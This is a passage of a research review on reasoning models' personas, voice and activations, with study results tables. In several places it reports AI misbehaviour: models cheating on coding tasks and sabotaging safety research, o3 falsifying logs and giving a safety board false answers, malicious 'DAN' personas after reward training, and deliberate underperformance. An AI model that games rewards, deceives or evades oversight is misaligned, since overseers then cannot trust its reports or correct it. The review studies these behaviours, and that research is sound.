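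Betley (2026) warns instead, in *RL creates split personas*, that a model can end up with a different persona for each kind of situation, because reinforcement learning doesn't reward consistency for its own sake. If a model earns reward by cheating on difficult coding tasks, it learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in similar situations. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general lesson, but part of the specific one remains.

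Betley's main example is Claude Mythos 5, which reasoned during a test that publishing a malicious package on the real internet would not be okay, then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was simulated. The post has no new experiments, and Betley calls the idea likely but far from proven. Marks and colleagues report that, in earlier work, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research. But a commenter on Betley's post cites an August 2026 Anthropic report in which similar training made Claude Opus 4.8 keen on reward without making it broadly malicious. That result fits Betley's idea better than it fits simple persona selection.

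### What each explanation predicts

| Test | One policy | Register | Shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt gives the model another persona | Its conduct hardly changes. If it does change, the voice changes too | Its conduct changes to suit the persona, and the voice stays much the same | The voice stays wherever the prompt resembles the training traces. No prediction about conduct |
| Developers train one persona | The change spreads to the model's other roles | That character changes, and the others mostly keep their differences | The voice changes only if the new text has a different manner |
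| Developers retrain only the voice | Conduct shifts as well | Conduct stays the same, unless the new manner suggests a different sort of person | The voice follows the new text, and conduct stays the same |
| Researchers compare activations across checkpoints | Persona representations fade or merge during reinforcement learning | They survive and still affect behaviour, and the voice has a separate representation that any persona can use | The voice's representation appears when traces enter the data, whatever happens to the personas |

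All three explanations allow the voice to stay the same under a new persona (first row), so an experiment that counts "wait" and "hmm" under several personas can't distinguish between them unless it also measures what the model does. The strongest evidence against the one-policy explanation would be a large, steady difference in conduct between characters who share a voice, such as shortcut rates of 5% and 60%, especially if the gap were as wide at the end of reinforcement learning as at the start. If the gap shrank with training while the voice stayed the same, that would be evidence against the register explanation.

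*Open Character Training* (2025) trained 11 personas, from humorous to malevolent, into three open chat models with little or no effect on general ability. This is some evidence that character and competence are not completely merged. The result doesn't show whether the change reached the models' other roles. Even if it spread a little, that would not refute the register explanation, since traits may leak between characters that share a network.

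Retraining the voice is the most direct test and the hardest to do without changing anything else. Training on another model's traces would also bring in new methods and perhaps new values. A better design would train one copy of the model on its own traces rewritten in fuller prose, with every step and decision kept, and a control copy on paraphrases in the original style. If only the first copy became, say, more willing to cheat, the voice and the disposition would be linked, which would count against the shared-data explanation. The register explanation could still hold, but only if the fuller prose plausibly suggested a writer who cheats.

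On the last row, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for traits such as "evil", taken from Olmo 3 early in pretraining, could still steer the finished model. This favours the register explanation over the one-policy explanation. But the experiments used the Instruct version, not the Think version with its long traces, and a direction that can steer a model isn't necessarily one the model normally uses.

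Two earlier findings limit the simplest versions of both explanations. In almost every zero-RL run that started without "wait", the model became far more accurate but did not acquire the word, so reinforcement learning does not automatically produce the voice. A supporter of the one-policy explanation must instead argue that training merges dispositions and spreads whichever voice is already present. The Allen Institute's zero-RL run more than doubled how often Olmo 3 wrote "wait", with no new text to imitate, so shared data can explain why the model uses the word but not how often.

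Betley's split personas would complicate all four tests. If conduct depends more on the kind of task than on the character named in the prompt, a model might cheat equally often on hard programming problems whether it plays a scrupulous engineer or a lazy one. A researcher who tested only those problems would conclude that the model had one policy, though it might behave differently in a conversation about a lost wallet. Researchers would need to vary the situation as well as the character, as linguists do when they compare a writer's memoirs with the same writer's speeches.

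## What happens to the voice when the model is given a different persona?

When a reasoning model plays a character, its reply should sound like the character, but its trace need not. A model playing Elizabeth Bennet at Pemberley could think in her voice, wondering why Mr Darcy looks at her that way, or it could remind itself to keep her polite and ironic. All three explanations allow the trace to keep its usual manner, so the more useful results also show what the model does in character or what it takes to change the voice.

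### Thinking as the character, or about the character

*Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults in the way reasoning models play roles. The models concentrate on the task and forget who they are playing (attention diversion), and they reason in a formal, structured way that doesn't suit the character (style drift). An earlier paper, *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025), had proposed that models should reason from the character's point of view, so that a historical figure would think with the knowledge and biases of their own time.

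Tang and colleagues tried to teach this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using role-play data built from the scripts of 940 films and television shows. They instructed a reasoning model to write traces that focused on the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motives, and trained Llama to imitate them. Next, they had the reasoning model write traces in two styles, one that stuck to facts and one that drew on the character's knowledge. They treated the factual style as better in scenes of logical analysis and the other as better in scenes of lively interaction. They then trained Llama on the contrast between the better and worse traces, much as Olmo 3 was trained in preference tuning.

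| Version of Llama 3 | Role-play score on CharacterBench | Relevance of the trace to the character (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the dialogues alone | 3.19 | No trace |
| Trained on ordinary reasoning traces | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The same model, forced to think for longer | 3.05 | 3.56 |
| Style training only | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| Role reminders only | 3.60 | 3.81 |
| Role reminders and style training | 3.69 | 3.83 |

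The role reminders account for nearly all the gain in relevance, which is only 0.29 of a point on scores given by GPT-4o. The traces therefore became somewhat more in character, but they may not have taken on the character's voice.

The third row tests words such as "wait" more directly. Whenever the model was about to stop thinking, the researchers replaced the stop signal with a phrase such as "wait". The model's score for keeping to the character's attributes fell from 4.14 to 2.58, and its score for seeming human fell from 2.68 to 2.14. On SocialBench, which uses multiple-choice questions about characters and social situations, its score barely changed, from 61.1 to 61.5. The added thinking seems to have hurt the model when it was playing a character, but not when it was picking an answer. The researchers didn't test equally long traces without the added phrases, so the extra length could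 be the cause.

Style drift fits poorly with the register explanation, because a register for working things out should fade in a scene with little to work out. It fits the shared-data explanation better, because the formal manner carried over into role-play and shifted a little when Llama imitated different text. But deciding what a character would say also requires working things out, and planning from outside the character may be a sensible way to do it.

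In *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to separate two kinds of thinking that they say earlier methods confuse. The model first writes a hidden plan in the third person, describing the character and the scene. It then writes the visible reply, which can include the character's own thoughts along with actions and speech. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on dialogues that another model had rewritten into this format.

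On one benchmark, the fine-tuned model scored 48.6 out of 100 without the hidden plan and 50.9 with it. Fidelity to the character improved most, by 3.2 points. Reinforcement learning, with a judge model that compared pairs of replies, raised the average to 53.1. Neither the judge model nor the final evaluator saw the plan. So a plan that was not written in the character's voice made the reply slightly more faithful to the character, as we would expect from the register explanation.

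Du and colleagues also saw reinforcement learning narrow the form of the replies. In one run, a single arrangement of thoughts, actions and speech made up more than 90% of the replies by step 28. When they first rewrote the fine-tuning examples into many different arrangements, the most common arrangement stayed between 43% and 54% of replies for 100 steps. The variety in those examples seems to have determined whether the training settled on one form.

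According to a user's guide to DeepSeek V4, which Tabbit reposted, the model's role-play thinking can be either the character's inner monologue or pure analysis, and by default the model chooses based on the complexity of the scene. SourcePulse's *deepseek_v4_rolepaly_instruct* attributes the guide to the GitHub user victorchen96. This evidence is informal, but if the guide is right, the voice of V4's trace is partly a choice between styles the model already has.

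Other researchers reward in-character thinking directly. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a language model grades whether the trace follows the character's worldview, which may include impulsive or unwise aims, instead of looking for the best conclusion. This could teach a model to write a convincing monologue that has little to do with how it chooses its reply. Google's accidental penalty, for example, changed what a model mentioned in its reasoning much more than what it did. The graders also check that the reply carries out the plan in the trace, which partly guards against this mismatch.

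*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that outside role-play, models have mostly been poor at following instructions about the wording of their traces. It finds that the newest models are better at this but still struggle to keep following such instructions over very long traces.

### Sounding like a child and solving like an adult

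Character is more than a way of speaking, so a persona should also change what a model does. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this by giving three small open reasoning models six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher, and 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, the English school-leaving exam. A model that stayed in role would fail questions above its role's level.

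When the prompt only named the role, the models correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions that were too difficult for the role, and their overall accuracy was within one percentage point of their accuracy with no role at all. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the traces for "role voice" from 0 to 2, and the averages ranged from 1.2 to 1.5. Sarapat and colleagues conclude that role prompts change how models express themselves without reliably limiting what they can do.

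The voice scores may overstate how much the model's voice changed. Olmo 3 Think averaged 1.22 over the six roles, with a standard deviation of 0.82, which is very large on a two-point scale. Those are about the figures we would see if three roles scored 1.95 and three scored 0.47. The model's usual voice would already suit a college student or a university teacher, so the average could hide that it still sounds much like a graduate when playing a kindergartener.

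Prompts that spelled out the limits had more effect on two of the models. When they could answer "idk" to questions beyond their role, accuracy on those questions fell from 84% to 37% for Google's Gemma 4 and from 90% to 43% for Qwen3.5. Their voice scores also fell slightly, which shows that a model can act more like a character while sounding less like it.

Olmo 3 Think ignored all these prompts, and its accuracy on the difficult questions stayed between 79% and 82%. Its behavior changed only when the researchers also wrote the start of its response, in words that recalled the role. Accuracy on the difficult questions then dropped to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. Accuracy on questions the character should be able to answer also fell, from 88% to 51%, and the reasoning became much less coherent. The prewritten opening may have done more to confuse the model than to put it in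 character.

Olmo behaved as the one-policy explanation predicts, since its choices barely depended on the role. But the test covered only a narrow kind of choice, because it required models that had learned to answer exam questions correctly to fail on purpose. A scrupulous engineer and a lazy one would both get the algebra right, so equal accuracy is little evidence of whether both would take a shortcut. The results for Gemma and Qwen also show that a reasoning model can underperform on purpose when the role clearly requires it.

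### Does reinforcement learning flatten the characters?

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, looked at whether reinforcement learning itself makes models less responsive to personas. They gave models 16 personas, including experts, schoolchildren and people with various jobs, and measured

stability = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona

A model that scores 30% as a carpenter and 50% as a mathematician has a stability of 0.6. Among released models, the Qwen3 family was more stable than Llama 3 or Gemma 3. The Qwen3 models either had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or learned from models that had.

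It is tempting to read high stability as a sign that the personas have merged. The mathematics in the same paper suggests a less dramatic reading. Oh and colleagues suppose that each answer has a style, that a persona only changes how likely each style is, and that training uses the KL penalty described earlier. The best policy then satisfies

new share of a style ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

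where μ is the style's success rate before training and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a plain style succeeds 60% of the time and a childlike one 20%, and the model uses them equally. With β = 0.5, the weights are 4.8 and 2.3, so the plain style's share rises from 50% to 68%. However small β becomes, its share never passes 75%. In this idealised case, the reward thins out the weaker style but doesn't eliminate it.

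A similar formula gives each persona's accuracy after training that includes that persona. With β = 0.5, a persona that starts at 60% ends at 92%, and one that starts at 20% ends at 65%. Stability rises from 0.33 to 0.71, although the model still treats the two personas separately. The gap narrows because the weaker persona has more mistakes to remove. High stability on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that the characters have merged.

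A better test is whether the model can still stay in character when the task calls for it. Oh and colleagues used several methods to train copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on grade-school word problems. They measured average accuracy and stability on MATH-500, and persona consistency on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
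| None beyond the released model | 42.5% | 0.62 | 3.19 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 34.6% | 0.81 | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.68 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with a random persona in each prompt | 47.1% | 0.82 | 3.41 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning weakened the characters by only 0.13, while imitating worked solutions weakened them five times as much. Similarly, Olmo 3 lost most of the variety in its answers while imitating other models, not during reinforcement learning.

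The last row is harder to reconcile with the one-policy explanation. The reward still depended only on correct answers, yet the model ended up better at staying in character than it was at the start. If reinforcement learning inevitably fused a model's characters, adding personas to the prompts should not have been enough to reverse the effect. However, the study looked only at a small model's answers to easy problems and didn't examine separate reasoning traces.

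Character may also matter less to reasoning as models grow. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effect of a persona on two reasoning benchmarks was largest at 7 billion and close to noise at 14 billion. One model at the top of the range is not enough to establish a trend. If the trend is real, large models would solve problems in much the same way under any persona. We would expect this from either a shared working register or a single policy.

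### Characters that training brings out

A prompt gives the model a persona for one conversation, while training can change its default persona, and the model sometimes names the new persona in its reasoning trace. The best-known case comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of models that become broadly malicious after narrow training, such as training on insecure code.

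Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and to a version of it without safety training. A language model grader rewarded inaccurate answers in one of four areas: code, health, law or car maintenance. The trained models began to give harmful or unethical answers to unrelated questions, and the effect was much stronger in the version without safety training.

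Their traces changed too. The original o3-mini often mentioned in its reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for bad answers sometimes named another persona instead, such as a "bad boy persona", an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", a character that people describe in prompts to make a chatbot ignore its rules). Wang and colleagues used o3-mini to count such mentions and found them on substantially more prompts in these models than in models rewarded for correct advice.

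The reward was only a number and did not describe a villain, so the model must have learned these characters earlier. "DAN", for example, is a name from the internet. The persona selection model predicts this result, since bad advice is evidence of a careless or malicious adviser. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning erases the characters, although this training was brief, used an unusual reward, and was far smaller than the training that made o3-mini a reasoning model.

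The old character also seems to have remained recoverable. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and found that fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the malice completely. One explanation is that the insecure-code training had changed which character the model played more than it had changed the characters themselves. But it is unclear how much naming a persona shapes the model's conduct. "Bad boy" may be a label the model puts on behaviour it has already learned.

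o3 provides the contrast. OpenAI's March 2026 study of o3 examined a checkpoint from late in the main reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In the scenario with readings above a permitted limit, the model took the misaligned action in 95.2% of samples. The researchers found no trace in which it adopted a misaligned persona like the "bad boy". They also ran some of the questions that other researchers had used to reveal general malice, and found no misaligned answers or reasoning there.

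So a model can behave badly under pressure without presenting itself as a bad character. A supporter of the one-policy explanation might say that such a model reasons without a persona, calculating what will be rewarded, and takes on a character only in its answer. o3 reasoned more about graders and oversight as training went on, partly in its private vocabulary, but its misaligned actions did not always increase as well. In a scenario where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, misaligned actions were about as common at the end of this training as at the start. Across many of the scenarios the rate rose or stayed high, so the training may account for some of the misconduct but not all of it.

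The two cases also differ in what the reward favoured. Wang and colleagues rewarded bad answers, whereas o3 was learning to solve hard tasks. Successful cheating stayed very rare in o3's training environments, so its rewards did little to encourage a villainous persona. A third result from Wang and colleagues falls between the two cases. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, but they did deceive and sabotage oversight more often. Misconduct can evidently spread to some extent without a recognisable character behind it.

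The missing persona is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI says the reasons for o3's misaligned actions cannot be read directly from its chain of thought. If the text doesn't show why the model falsified a log, it may not show which character was doing it either. After safety training, falsification in that scenario fell to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has learned not to write such thoughts down.

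### How one personality's goblins reached the others

Wording can also spread from one persona to the others, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear example. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming, and OpenAI didn't investigate further until GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

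This time OpenAI noticed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. That personality, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

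To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This was unintentional, and happened because the reward favoured a playful style and playful answers sometimes mentioned goblins.

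That explains why Nerdy answers mentioned goblins, but not why other answers did. Training applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without that prompt, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

If goblin mentions rise by the same factor in two personalities, the ratio between their rates stays the same. Suppose 80 in 8,000 Nerdy responses mention a goblin before the rise, compared with 1 in 8,000 of the others. If both rates quadruple, to 320 and 4 in 8,000, Nerdy responses are still 80 times as likely to mention one. We would see this if training raised the word's logit by the same amount whatever the prompt, because adding 1.39 to the logit of a rare word roughly quadruples its probability in any context. OpenAI did not test this explanation.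 If it is correct, the tic is a change in vocabulary that all the personalities share, and the differences between them remain.

The tic then had a second way to spread. Developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, so the words that reinforcement learning has made common end up in the text that the next model imitates. The next model writes them more readily, and its own outputs may in turn become examples. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

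OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI eventually added an instruction to Codex telling it not to mention them.

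OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reused outputs, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from those outputs and how much came directly from reinforcement learning. The published counts come from ChatGPT's answers, not from its reasoning traces. Traces could spread a habit in the same way, but nobody has tracked whether a word such as "wait" spreads like this in a large commercial model.

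The one-policy explanation predicts that a change in one persona will spread to the others, and here one did, though it was only a choice of metaphor. OpenAI counted creature words and did not measure whether the other personalities also became more playful or whether their aims changed. The shared-data explanation fits GPT-5.5 well, because that model learned the habit from text written by its predecessors. It fits less well with the rise that OpenAI saw during training without the Nerdy prompt, where a reward in one setting seems to have changed the wording in another. The register explanation fits the goblins least well, because they began as one personality's joke and appeared where the situation didn't call for them.

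## What do a model's internal activations show about personas during reasoning?

A trace can sound much the same whichever character the model is playing, so researchers have also looked for characters in the activations, the numbers the network computes at every token. The usual method starts with two sets of responses, one in which the model shows a trait and one in which it doesn't. Averaging the activations in each set and subtracting gives a direction called a persona vector:

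v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To read the trait at any step of a trace, researchers measure how far the activation a at that step points in this direction:

score = (a · v) / |v|

If an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for cautious responses and (1, −1) for reckless ones, v would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A step with activation (2, 1) would score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2, and a later step at (5, 5) would score 7, so the model would have moved towards caution. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Steering means adding v to the activations as the model writes, which pushes it towards the trait. Subtracting v pushes it away, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests this as a remedy when fine-tuning has accidentally changed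 a model's character.

### Eight personas for eight stages of work

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, applied this method to every step of a reasoning trace. They took eight personas from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 account of the stages of human problem solving. The interpreter restates the question, the analyst looks for its structure, and the planner sets out an approach. The solver carries it out, the explorer tries alternatives, the verifier checks results, the monitor tracks progress and confusion, and the arbiter commits to an answer. They call the eight scores, as they rise and fall together, a "polylogue", and say the term doesn't imply that the model contains separate agents.

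For the planner, Herrmann and colleagues generated one set of responses with a prompt like "Respond like a strategic planner" and the other with "Do not plan or outline". When a model wrote a trace before its answer, they averaged only over the text after the trace. The vectors therefore describe how a model answers as a planner, but they used them to interpret how it reasons.

The experiments included three reasoning models with 8 to 15 billion parameters (a Qwen model trained on R1's traces, Phi-4-reasoning and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano) and one ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The models answered 2,660 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects from law to physics. On average, the interpreter persona was most active at the start of a response and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and the solver active in between.

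To check whether the text matched the activations, another language model was used to label each paragraph with one persona. The labels followed a similar arc, but they also showed a difference that was mostly absent from the activations. The chat model almost never explored alternatives in its text, yet its explorer score stayed up. It may have considered alternatives without writing them down, or the explorer vector may pick up something other than exploring.

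A stricter test went paragraph by paragraph. For each one, Herrmann and colleagues ranked the eight personas by score and checked where the labelled persona came. A first place earned 1, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on. Random ranking earns 0.34 on average. Always ranking the personas by how common their labels are, without looking at the activations, does better than that:

| Model | Ranking by activations | Ranking by how common each label is |
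|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen trained on R1's traces | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The match is weak, but giving each paragraph only one label makes it look slightly weaker than it is, because a paragraph can include exploration, calculation and checking.

The scores did help to predict whether an answer would be right. In the Qwen model trained on R1's traces, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a high monitor score at the very last step, which makes sense if the model was still unsure when it had to commit. But eight random directions predicted correctness about as well as the eight personas. One reason may be that the persona vectors overlap so much. Herrmann and colleagues measured their effective number with

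effective rank = 1 / Σ p²

where p is the share of the variation that lies along each independent direction. Eight equally important directions would give 8, and shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% would give 2.4. The real figures ran from 1.9 to 3.7.

Finally, Herrmann and colleagues steered each model using its five most predictive combinations of persona and paragraph. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models and fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. The smallest gain amounts to only four of the test's 504 questions, and they report no significance tests.

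None of the eight personas has aims that could conflict with another's, and I would expect the same arc from anyone who reads a question, works on it and answers it. A scrupulous engineer and a lazy one would both begin by interpreting the problem. Another study of activations, *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), has the same limit. It relates the path a model's activations take on programming problems to what the model is doing in its text, and the strongest links are with changing strategy and keeping track of uncertainty, which any character might do.

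### Several voices, or one person arguing?

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that models such as R1 reason well because they simulate a debate between perspectives. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to R1, QwQ-32B and four chat models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four behaviours in each trace: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them.

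After adjusting for trace length, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to question itself repeatedly than DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to keep shifting perspective. The gaps between QwQ and its chat counterpart were larger, at 46 and 38 points. The chat models, which ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters, rarely did either. R1 did both more often on harder problems.

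Gemini also judged how many perspectives each trace contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, and assigned every word to one of them. It found five perspectives in a chemistry trace by R1, including a sceptical checker that scored low on agreeableness. It found seven in a trace about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", including one that tried to preserve the original meaning and objected that a draft "adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original". DeepSeek-V3's trace had only one perspective.

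To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the truth (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The judge is therefore good at telling real speakers apart, but every debate had at least two, so the test doesn't show how often the judge would find several speakers in one person's private notes. A mathematician who writes "Try induction. No, the base case fails. What about contradiction?" is one person, even though she has questioned herself, changed approach and disagreed. The scoring scheme gives "Wait, that can't be right..." as an example of a conflict of perspectives, so a model that writes like R1 will score high almost by definition.

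The evidence from activations is harder to dismiss as something a judge imagined. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces, Kim and colleagues picked a feature that responds to words like "Oh!" that express surprise in conversation. They tested its effect on Countdown puzzles, which ask for a target such as 32 using arithmetic on the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. Steering the model toward the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and steering away from it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

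The steered traces had more of all four conversational behaviours and about six more explicit checks each. They also activated about 316 more distinct personality-related features, out of 5,455. But the features that became more active included "informal expressions of confusion or frustration", which fits "hmm" and doesn't require a separate personality. The extra checks might explain much of the improvement, although in Kim and colleagues' statistical model most of the effect did not come through checking or the other three strategies they measured.

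### What rewarding correct answers brought out

Kim and colleagues then tested whether these habits appear without anyone teaching them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on Countdown puzzles for 250 steps. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format, with none for conversation. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%.

At step 40 the model was trying combinations mechanically. By step 120 it wrote things like "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", and the judge found two personas, one methodical and one more adventurous. Questions and conflicts became more frequent throughout. Shifts of perspective rose until about step 160, then declined as the model found answers with fewer changes of approach. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the perspectives were rarely reconciled.

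This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Kou and colleagues that reinforcement learning on a base model almost never introduces the word "wait", because a model can come to doubt its results more often using other words, such as "maybe" or "no luck".

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the dialogue form itself helps. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on solutions to 500 puzzles written as dialogues between two to four named characters, and another on solutions to the same puzzles written in a single voice. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the copy trained on dialogue solved about 38% of the puzzles and the other solved 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

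An argumentative format can be a better starting point than a monologue, at least for small models on puzzles where the solver has to abandon many attempts. The Qwen copy with no fine-tuning eventually caught up, so the format isn't necessary. The benefit doesn't depend on having several characters. A single narrator who questioned every step might have done as well, but neither training set contained one.

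### Features the base model already has

Two studies compared reasoning models with their base models to see whether reasoning training creates new internal mechanisms, as we might expect if it created a new agent.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, when a model drops one approach for another. They collected traces from the Llama model that Kim and colleagues steered, which was trained on R1's output, and ran them through both that model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average shortly before a backtrack (8 to 13 tokens earlier worked best). The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

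The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack much more, but neither vector had this effect on the base model. Evidently the base model already had the signal, and fine-tuning taught it to respond by backtracking. The vector didn't work by directly raising the probability of "wait", which suggests that it represents something more abstract, perhaps a sense that the current approach has a problem. Ward and colleagues studied only this pair of models, and the signal was present in many places where no backtracking followed.

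Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild nine reasoning models out of their bases. For each pair, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, then learned a vector for each kind that would push the base model to take that step. The base model then solved problems by itself until its next token differed from the one the reasoning model would have chosen. At that point they identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking and steered the base model with the matching vector. They scored the result by

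share of the gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On grade-school word problems, for example, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 69.5%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from that base with only reinforcement learning, scored 97.2%. Steering raised the base model's score to 95.5%, closing 94% of the gap.

| How the reasoning model was trained | Average share of the gap recovered |
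|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (four models) | about 76% |
| Imitation of R1's traces (four models) | about 11% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | about 20% |

In the first group, the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. When they replaced the learned vectors with random ones in two of those models, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation changes the steps themselves. The low figures could also mean that their method is bad at finding the right vectors for imitation-trained models. The hybrid also gets a good deal of help from the reasoning model, which determines exactly where it changes course.

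The nine pairs include the one Ward and colleagues studied. Steering its base model recovered essentially nothing, which agrees with their finding that steering didn't make the base model backtrack.

In these models, the familiar voice also goes with larger changes inside the network. QwQ and the models trained on R1's traces write "wait" constantly, while Open-Reasoner-Zero almost never does. The voice and the internal changes probably both come from imitating other models' traces. If a uniform voice were a sign that reinforcement learning had reshaped the model, we would expect the opposite. However, these models have at most 32 billion parameters, and laboratories train their largest models with far more reinforcement learning.

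### Where the Assistant sits

While these studies look for steps of reasoning, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for whole characters. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, ranging from "evaluator" and "analyst" to "ghost", "bard" and "leviathan". The models answered 240 questions in each role under five prompts, and the researchers used another language model to filter out responses that didn't express the role. They then averaged the activations for each role to represent each character as a point in a shared space.

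The main direction of variation on this map was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from professional roles to fantastical ones, with the ordinary Assistant near the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation as itself minus its average across the roles. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, but when steered away from the Assistant along this axis, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

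Some conversations move a model along the axis without any steering. Coding and editing kept all three models near the Assistant end, while conversations about emotional distress or the model's own nature pulled them away. When Lu and colleagues stopped the activations of Qwen and Llama from leaving the normal range, harmful responses to role-play prompts fell by nearly 60%. Performance on four benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics, didn't get worse.

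The axis seems to predate the Assistant. For Gemma, Lu and colleagues passed the same role-play responses through the base model and got an almost identical map. This is weak evidence, because both networks were reading the same text, which was full of clues to the role. In a better test, they steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from the finished models, then had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering made the base models describe themselves more often as therapists and consultants and less often in religious terms. So the Assistant appears to grow out of helpful human characters in the pretraining data, as the persona selection model would predict.

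The map covers replies in conversation, so it doesn't show whose voice a reasoning trace is in. Scoring the trace and the answer separately would help test this. If the trace scored as close to the Assistant end as the answer did, that would support the view that the model treats the trace as the Assistant's own thinking. If the trace scored far from that end on every problem, that would favour the view that the model reasons in a separate mode.

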